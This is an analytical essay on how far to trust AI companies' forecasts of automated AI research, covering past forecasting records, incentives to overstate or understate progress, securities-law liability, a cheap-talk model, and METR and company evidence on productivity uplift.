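Greenblatt, a skeptic, was more accurate than Amodei about the share of code AI would write in 2025, but he was too cautious in almost all his predictions for 2026. In November 2025 he used the trend in METR's measurements as a reason for caution, extending it to predict that AI would have an even chance of completing 16-hour software tasks by the end of 2026. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with "at least" 16 hours by June, and said this was close to the limit of what its tests could measure. Greenblatt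 had also expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 much less than METR's November estimate for Anthropic.

Amodei was also too cautious, at least about the speed of research. He told Patel in early 2026 that coding models were making the company perhaps 15% to 20% faster overall, and he imagined the speedup growing gradually to 25% and then 40%. METR's central estimate of the speedup for October was roughly 100%.

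Skeptics have been most wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 they could still reasonably say that an Olympiad medal proved little about research, because the problems are designed to have solutions that a clever teenager can find in a few hours. About sixteen months later, Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which refuted the argument that AI can solve only problems whose answers somebody already knows. The proof doesn't show that AI can work out what is worth proving, because Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859 and mathematicians had long agreed that it mattered.

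### Simon and the early forecasters

Overconfidence about AI is much older than the AI companies. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Simon had no financial stake in these predictions. He had watched early programs improve quickly on tasks that people find difficult, and assumed that progress on other tasks would follow.

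In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. The experts' predictions contradicted one another, and Armstrong and Sotala couldn't distinguish them from non-experts' predictions or from older ones that had already failed.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, but it applies only partly to the current forecasts. The earlier forecasters were mostly guessing about the distant future and about machines that nobody knew how to build. OpenAI and Clark are forecasting two or three years ahead, based on systems that already do part of the work. Still, a short deadline and inside knowledge aren't enough to make a forecast accurate. In emails from 2017, Ilya Sutskever expected AI to solve robotics within three years, which didn't happen.

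### What people get wrong

The errors depend a good deal on what people were predicting. Outsiders have mostly underestimated AI's test scores. Executives at the leading companies have correctly predicted the direction of AI use inside those companies, but have usually expected changes months too soon. Their predictions about AI use elsewhere have been early by much more. AI was writing perhaps 30% of the code in ordinary businesses at the point when Amodei had seemed to promise 90%.

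A forecast Amodei made to Patel in 2023 shows how the last kind of error happens. He said that within three years AI could be hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he was disappointed because he had added his own assumption that such a system would automate large parts of office work. Amodei now separates what AI can do from its economic effects. He is much surer about when powerful AI will exist than about when it will earn trillions of dollars, which he thinks could take up to five years longer.

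The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, offers a partial check on this pattern. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Counting partial hits as half, its predictions up to the 2024 edition scored 75% on what companies would build and adopt, 63% on research, and 38% on investment and geopolitics. It too found that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened soon after the year ended.

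If companies' forecasts about their own work tend to come true late, one correction is to add time. How much depends on whether delays grow with the length of the forecast. Suppose Anthropic reached 90% nine to fifteen months after Amodei's forecast, which allowed six at most. The same delay of three to nine months would move Clark's date from the end of 2028 to between spring and autumn 2029. But Anthropic would also have taken 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as Amodei allowed. Clark spoke 31 months before his deadline, so the same proportion would give a date between 2030 and late 2032. One case can't show which correction is better.

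The record of past forecasts may not apply to Clark's, because his is of a different kind. No company leader's dated prediction that AI would do an important part of AI research without people has yet reached its date. The closest is Amodei's remark that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026. Two months after that date, Anthropic attributed just over 80% of its merged lines of code to Claude, and engineers were still directing and reviewing the work. Amodei told Patel that there is a big difference in productivity between 90% and 100%. The company forecasts that have roughly come true were about AI doing more of the work, and they are weak evidence about when it will do all of it.

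### Which forecasts people remember

The table above, like any list of its kind, is a biased sample. It includes Musk's robotaxi forecasts because they are famous, and they are famous because he was so wrong. Nobody collects modest forecasts, such as those from executives who said in 2023 that models would be somewhat better at coding by 2024. Companies have the opposite bias, since they remind the public of the forecasts that came true. Neither kind of list can show how often someone is right, because that requires a full record of the person's forecasts.

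Later accounts have further distorted the record. By January 2026, Fortune was reporting that Amodei had given six to nine months for his 90% forecast to come true, which made him look more accurate than he was. It called the forecast largely true at Anthropic and cited one product as evidence. ITPro reported the timeframe as six months and interpreted the forecast as covering the whole industry, which made him look less accurate. Amodei himself told Patel he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, although it was closer to eleven.

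The remedy is to choose the forecasts before anyone knows how they turn out. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It scored everyone on the same questions and identified people who were consistently better than the rest. The State of AI Report does something similar on a small scale. It grades itself, as OpenAI did, but it fixes the wording of its forecasts a year in advance and gives a reason for each verdict, so readers can see when it has been generous.

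Predicting next year's test scores accurately doesn't give others much reason to trust a forecaster's view on whether AI will take over the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely than the others to hold any particular view about the long-term dangers.

Greenblatt worries that criticism like his will teach executives to stop making testable predictions. He wants more of them, covering the next three to twelve months and using a more useful measure than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI can complete alone. When Altman announced OpenAI's March 2028 goal, he said the company wanted to "define what that means", TechRadar reported. OpenAI could do that now, before it knows whether its system will pass, by publishing the tasks, the pass mark and the amount of human help it will allow.

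## Which way the incentives push

In early November 2026 Anthropic made three statements about a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in a system card that its newest model had not met it. The next day it told investors that the company had. It is hard to explain all three statements by assuming that AI companies always exaggerate their progress or always play it down. They have reasons to do both, and which they do depends largely on their audience.

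### Reasons to overstate

The pressure from investors is the easiest to quantify. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Each extra dollar in the share price would therefore have raised about $800 million more for Anthropic.

Investors also had to believe in extraordinary growth. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion before the listing, and PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that this made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year, so annual revenue would have to grow five- to sevenfold. The company's spending commitments equal about thirteen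 years of revenue at the same rate. The claim that AI will speed up its own development is one of the few that could make such figures look reasonable.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop"), and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

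Now that the shares are trading, the founders have some protection from this pressure. They hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so disappointed shareholders can't easily replace them, although a falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and pay staff. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that people now expect it to do so next year, which gives the company a reason to impress investors for some months more.

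Fast timelines also appeal to recruits, because ambitious researchers want to be where the important work is happening. Warnings about AI's risks can attract them too. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had joined because of its reputation for safety, according to the news site The State of AI.

Customers matter less, though some do need persuading, since AI companies increasingly charge for the amount of text a model processes. R&D World mentions users of the coding tool GitHub Copilot who said that switching to such billing would raise their monthly costs from $29 to nearly $750. A business is more likely to accept bills like that if it expects next year's model to be much better. But customers can try the current model, and few care whether it also does Anthropic's research.

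For several years OpenAI also had a contract that rewarded it for announcing AGI. Its original agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies changed the agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel agreed. The panel's agreement would still have allowed OpenAI to stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. The companies removed that provision in April 2026, and the payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technological progress. Under the published terms, OpenAI gained nothing from Microsoft when Greg Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived.

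### Reasons to understate

Safety policies give companies a reason to report slower progress, because crossing a threshold creates work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration when two things are true:

- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
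- The cause is plausibly AI's own contribution rather than, for example, more computing power.

OpenAI set itself a much higher threshold with a harsher consequence. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would halt development if AI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, unless the company had already worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind has thresholds for both the automation and the acceleration of AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google listed both as "not reached" when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold.

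Companies also have reason to be cautious because announcing that they are close to automating their research invites new rules, lawsuits and angry voters. The law does little to offset the incentives to mislead. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 made it illegal for the developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine was $1 million per violation, while Anthropic stood to gain $800 million from a one-dollar rise in its offer price.

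Companies also hide progress from one another, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting parts of METR's study of acceleration. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The explanation is plausible, but a company with embarrassing data would give the same one, so outsiders can't tell when the motive for secrecy is innocent.

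### Who hears what

| Audience | What the company would like it to believe | What Anthropic said in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Progress is fast and the company is well run | "Closing the loop" is central to the business |
| Safety reviewers and regulators | Progress is still below the thresholds | AI speeds up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Governments it wants to act | Progress is fast and time is short | Recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" |
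| Rivals | As little as possible | Redactions |

Different audiences can also get opposite accounts of the same event. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk to investors only briefly and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Newspaper readers got a more alarming account ten days later, when AP (2026) ran a headline about calls for a slowdown above METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

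An AI company's messages to different audiences may differ without deliberate targeting. In *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 龙 quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who argues that an AI company often isn't a single actor. It contains the marketers and lawyers of a trillion-dollar business, researchers who want to build the next model, and a few would-be philosopher-kings sincerely worried about the future. If the lawyers write the share filing and the worried people write the essays, the messages will differ even if everybody is honest.

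### How much cheap talk can tell a listener

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, which here can stand for the true pace of AI research. The listener doesn't know the number and considers every value equally likely. The speaker wants the listener to believe the number is higher than it is by a fixed amount, b, and the listener knows this.

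Exact figures can't be credible in this situation. Suppose the true pace is 0.50 and the company wants the listener to believe it is 0.05 higher (b = 0.05). If the listener took numbers at face value, the company would say 0.55. The listener would learn to subtract 0.05, so the company would add more, until the numbers carried no information. Vague messages can remain credible because a company that wants to exaggerate has to claim a higher category, which may raise the listener's estimate more than the company wants.

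With b at 1/20, at most three messages can be credible:

| Message | True pace | What the listener believes on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Slow" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Fast" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A company whose true pace is 0.20 wants the listener to believe a slightly exaggerated 0.25. If it says "slow", the listener will believe 0.07; if "medium", 0.30; and if "fast", 0.73. The company truthfully says "medium" because that brings the listener's belief closest to 0.25.

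The dividing lines have to fall where the company doesn't mind which of two messages it sends. At 0.133 it wants the listener to believe 0.183, which is exactly halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. This condition makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 in this case. If the lowest category has width w and there are N categories, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. The total must equal 1 and w must be more than zero, so N categories are possible only if:

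2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. When b is 1/4, the left side is 1 for two categories. If b is 1/4 or more, the company would send the same message whatever the truth, so the listener would learn nothing.

"Fast" covers more than half of the range and "slow" only about an eighth, so a company that wants to look fast conveys much more when it admits to being slow. If a company wants to look slow instead, the lines move to 0.53 and 0.87, and "fast" becomes the most precise message. Readers should therefore give more weight to a statement that AI has doubled the pace of research when it appears in a safety report than when it appears in a pitch to investors.

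Companies often have to address both groups at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker can be more credible in public than in private, because the incentives to mislead two audiences in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose Anthropic wants investors to believe a number 0.25 above the truth and regulators to believe one 0.15 below it. In private, it could tell investors nothing credible and could credibly send regulators at most two different messages. If both groups hear the same statement, Anthropic cares equally about each, and its loss grows with the square of the gap between what a group believes and what Anthropic wants it to believe, then the two biases average to 0.05 upwards and three different messages become credible. For this reason, a share filing that regulators will also read deserves more trust than a private presentation, even without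 considering the law.

The model leaves out reputation. Its speaker talks to the listener only once, whereas Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code and people still quote this against him. A company that wants to be believed again next year has a reason to be accurate now. This incentive is strongest for claims with a clear result and a short deadline, and very weak for claims about AGI, a term the speaker can redefine.

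The argument from incentives also ignores the chance that someone will expose a false claim. If the claim would earn a company $1 billion but cost it $20 billion when exposed, honesty would be more profitable whenever the chance of exposure was above 5%. The argument also assumes that the speaker knows the truth. Anthropic knows roughly how fast its research went last month, but nobody knows whether AI will do research without people by the end of 2028, so even an unbiased company could tell outsiders only its best guess.

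### Two reassuring risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports partly to show that its models are safe enough to use, which gives it a reason to make progress look slow. METR has reviewed what two of these reports said about automated research, and each time it found a problem that made progress look slower.

Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR found the support for this conclusion inadequate. It objected that Anthropic's staff survey included too few people and asked questions that weren't detailed enough, and that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR kept its main objections in an updated review that took account of the changes it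 expected Anthropic to make.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated an important field of research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. Anthropic was right about the risk but had accepted weak evidence for the answer it wanted. Incentives often work by leading people to stop checking once the result looks good, so they rarely need to lie.

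The August report is the clearest case of understatement. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that it left out a caveat, included in the private version METR read, that the true figure might be higher. Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, so the public wording wasn't false, but the caveat mattered because the threshold was two. Readers of Benzinga's financial news story *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) learned that the company did not believe its research was going twice as fast, but had no way of knowing how close its estimate was to the threshold.

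The public wording also covered only part of the test. The policy counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so a company that measured 1.9 and was still speeding up might already have met the test. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

Some of the evidence suggests carelessness or ordinary caution rather than concealment. Anthropic chose to show METR the private version and let METR describe the difference. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the reports, came to think that Anthropic was revealing a lot of alarming information it didn't have to disclose, provided it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". The understatement was small, but it counts against the view that Anthropic exaggerates whenever it can, because the company was preparing to sell shares and "plausibly more than twice as fast" would have been better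 advertising.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares. A week later, it added third-quarter accounts and a new warning. It told investors that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

METR published its reviews on 5 November, making public the doubts Anthropic had held privately in August. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen from current models.

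Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card and the filing don't contradict each other, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. That is correct, but it also shows how much discretion the word "expect" gives Anthropic. In August the company could have used its expectations to say that it had met the threshold, and apparently chose not to. By November it was ready to say so, after its models had improved and METR's reviews had made the cautious wording harder to defend.

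The law may have given Anthropic another reason. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed such a case to proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible security problems without mentioning one it had already found. If Anthropic's staff had believed the company had already met the threshold, its lawyers could hardly have left "may imminently meet" in the document.

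The statement of 10 November is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double the company's pace of progress. A company could double its pace with its researchers still choosing every question, so the statement is not a forecast that AI will do research without people.

### Why a filing counts for more than an interview

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sue if the registration statement, the document Anthropic was amending, contained an untrue statement of an important fact or was misleading because of something it left out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. An investor who sues over an interview usually has to rely on the general rule against fraud, and must show that the speaker lied or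 was reckless about the truth.

In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" that gives extra legal protection to forecasts by companies that already report to the American securities regulator. A company can usually rely on it if it labels a forecast as one and adds meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without the warnings, an investor has to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But the statute excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering", so Anthropic couldn't use it for its November filings. The exclusion matters less than it seems to, because courts have a similar doctrine that may still protect a forecast surrounded by specific warnings.

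In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable for an opinion in a registration statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The company is liable if it didn't really hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor. Anthropic's statement that it expects to double the pace of progress is an opinion of this kind, so the law gives outsiders some assurance that the company believes it and has reasons for it, but no assurance that it will come true.

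The assurance will be weaker for Anthropic's future forecasts. Now that the company has public shareholders and reports to the regulator, the safe harbour can cover its executives' predictions about 2028 in a quarterly report or on an investor call.

Liability also makes general risk warnings less informative. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk, but hardly ever for including too many, so lawyers include everything. Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a list that also covered the company's relations with the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could make such warnings with unusually little consequence until it had to put them in a prospectus, under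 liability. That is true of specific claims, but a careful lawyer would include human extinction whether the company put the chance at 10% or at one in ten thousand, so investors learn very little from its presence in the list. The sentence about the acceleration threshold is more informative, because Anthropic added it and then changed it within about two weeks.

A lawsuit against Tesla suggests how courts would treat a missed date. Investors sued over what the company and Elon Musk had said about self-driving cars between 2019 and 2023. In 2024 Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed their complaint. She held that the safe harbour covered some of the statements because they were about Tesla's plans for the future. She also held that the investors hadn't made an adequate case for fraud over the rest.

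Tesla did worse when the claim was about the present. In the same year another judge of that court, Rita Lin, let car buyers proceed with a suit over Tesla's assurance that its cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. She didn't decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the safe harbour didn't protect the company because the buyers weren't suing as investors. But a buyer can in principle prove what a car's hardware could do on the day of the sale. By the same logic, Jack Clark runs almost no legal risk if no AI has built its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI's claim that it already has an automated research intern would be riskier to repeat in a prospectus.

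### Are the calls for a slowdown costly?

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and might also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the end of the month Altman and Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

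A real slowdown would be expensive for these companies, especially Anthropic, which would still have to pay for the computers it has ordered. But the expected cost of calling for a slowdown is only the cost of the slowdown multiplied by how much the call raises its probability. If a slowdown would cost Anthropic $100 billion and Amodei's essay made one more likely by one percentage point, the essay's expected cost was about $1 billion, which is small for a company that was about to raise more than $50 billion. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic refused in its filing to slow down on its own, so it would lose nothing unless its rivals slowed down too.

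The leading company might even gain from a slowdown for everyone, which would help preserve its lead. 龙 quotes an investor known as Serenity, who paraphrased Anthropic's June appeal as "please let us stay ahead, stop developing!" This explanation fits Anthropic better than Musk, whose company would lose its chance to catch up, although a company that is behind may also welcome a pause.

An act shows that a speaker is sincere only if it is harder for insincere speakers to do. The economist Michael Spence made this point in 1973 about education, which can impress employers only if it is harder for less able applicants. Amodei's proposed waiting period does badly by this standard. A company would lose almost nothing by keeping its models out of research for 90 days if it privately thought they were of little use there, but it would lose a great deal if it expected them to transform its work.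 The rule is therefore easiest to support for companies that don't believe their own forecasts, so support for it is weak evidence of belief.

On their own, the calls commit the companies to almost nothing, and they partly serve the companies' interests. They are better evidence that the leaders want credit for caution than that the leaders expect fully autonomous research by a particular date. The leaders may still be sincere. Amodei, for example, could believe everything he says and also be pleased that the policy suits Anthropic.

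Inviting evaluators into the company is a better signal, and according to Mowshowitz it is the only part of the programme that Anthropic will carry out whatever its rivals do. Outside evaluators are much more dangerous to a company that has been misleading people than to one that hasn't. Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR wrote, which reduces the danger considerably. Even so, METR was able to tell investors, just before the share sale, that the company had been more confident about its progress in public than in private.

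## What evidence from inside the companies shows

In March 2026 Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much work, and by October their informal estimate was about 12 times. METR concluded that autumn that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These numbers differ partly because the staff estimated uplift and METR estimated acceleration. Uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it, while acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. A large uplift can produce a much smaller acceleration, because someone who has ideas four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to test them on.

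### Eight times as much code

In June Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The 80% share does not by itself show a gain in productivity, since Claude might have written only what engineers would otherwise have typed. The eightfold increase is more informative, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

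If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what the engineer merged then. If people wrote that 20%, they would be writing more code by hand than before they had Claude, but one employee said they hadn't written any for about five months. This mismatch fits Anthropic's explanation that some of the other 20% is also Claude's work or comes from other software.

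Anthropic also uses two different baselines, comparing today's output with the years 2021 to 2025 early in the paper and with 2024 alone later. Output per person had already reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025, so the two comparisons can hardly both show an eightfold increase. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, says the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors. This is an average, so a few very heavy users could raise it far above the typical engineer's output.

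Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would never have paid someone to spend four years on them, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic also found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so some of the time saved on writing was lost waiting for review.

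Anthropic gives every new model a test that avoids the problem of counting lines of code. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result doesn't mean its real training sped up that much, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more useful, but it covers one narrow task with a goal that people set in advance.

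### Agents' working hours

OpenAI's main figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, measures how long its agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, including the time of agents started by other agents. A single agent left running day and night would supply 24 of those hours.

Running time is a strange measure of work, because an agent that spends ten hours on a hopeless approach adds ten hours to the total. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, they could do the same work in half as many agent-workdays, and the company would appear to be using AI less. The figure does show how quickly researchers' habits have changed, because before June the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's working time. OpenAI has since repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business,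 as an example of how better AI makes more work worth doing.

OpenAI's spending figures have similar limits. The figures, $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 at the 90th percentile, are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so a price cut would lower them even if nobody changed how they worked. Researchers don't pay these bills themselves, so the amounts are weaker evidence of what the agents are worth. "Researcher" also includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that a minority of staff do far more with agents than their colleagues, and that an average would describe neither group well.

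OpenAI's most persuasive evidence is that its researchers are asking other people for technical help less often. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance has fallen during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts asking for technical help in one of the main internal channels have also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. These changes are hard to explain by enthusiasm or wishful thinking, since nobody was skipping office hours to impress others. They show that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, which is one of many sources of delay.

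OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, and doesn't claim that research is going 3.1 times faster. It reasons that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time, and that computing power limits how many experiments they can run.

### How wrong people can be about their own speed

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people across its research teams. Anthropic asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, and the median answer was fourfold. It thought the true uplift was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

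*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. It then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment matters because developers who decide for themselves may use AI on the easy tasks, which would make it look faster than it is.

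Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. After finishing, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually increased the time by 19%.

The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest. The tools were much weaker than today's, the developers had only moderate experience with them, and people who know a large project very well have less to gain from help. The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the effect was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. The gap between perception and reality is more worrying, because these developers had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

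If Anthropic's staff misjudged their time by the same proportion, a perceived uplift of 4 would really be about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same proportion, though, because they use the tools all day and have had much longer to learn what the tools are good for. The trial mainly shows that self-reported figures could be far off even when people report them honestly.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

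In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but said they were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up slightly, though both intervals include no effect. But METR believed that the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing from the study.

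Many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest AI users tended not to take part. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and the lower pay probably made this worse. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they might have had to do them without AI.

METR's trial can miss a speedup if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. AI would cut the total by 16%, from 110 hours to 92. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR will measure no effect.

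Some developers who did submit tasks abandoned the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, but couldn't tell by how much. People become less willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful, so this kind of trial is likely to fail when its result would matter most.

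### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

METR's explanation is that people use AI for tasks that would take a long time by hand but have little value. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and works at the old speed the rest of the time. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the researcher can truthfully claim to be almost four times as fast. But without AI the researcher wouldn't have made the website, and the research would be about as far along.

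Anthropic's poll asked about projects people would have worked on regardless of AI, to try to exclude tasks they took on only because AI made them easier. METR suspects that staff answering Anthropic's surveys think instead about their current tasks, many of which are of that kind. If so, the fourfold figure is closer to METR's measure of speed than to its measure of value.

The answers about value have problems too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it studied. METR thinks this may be because they know about the trial and have corrected for it, but they could also have overcorrected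 or do work that suits AI less well.

METR recommends asking managers, who can compare what different people deliver, rather than relying on each person's estimate. But even a perfect survey of individuals would miss important factors, such as research that agents do by themselves or delays that arise between teams.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports altogether. He asked what an eightfold increase in code implied about research output, and concluded that uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2. His basic argument uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists often use when producing something takes more than one input:

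research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, and "other work" covers activities such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumed that β was one half, that the new code was as good as the old, and that AI helped only with coding. Under these assumptions, multiplying code by 8 multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

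Extra code may not help if something else is holding up the research. Kwa therefore allowed for different values of σ, which measures how easily code can take the place of other work. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of the other work, but as σ rises, code can replace that work more easily.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
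| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

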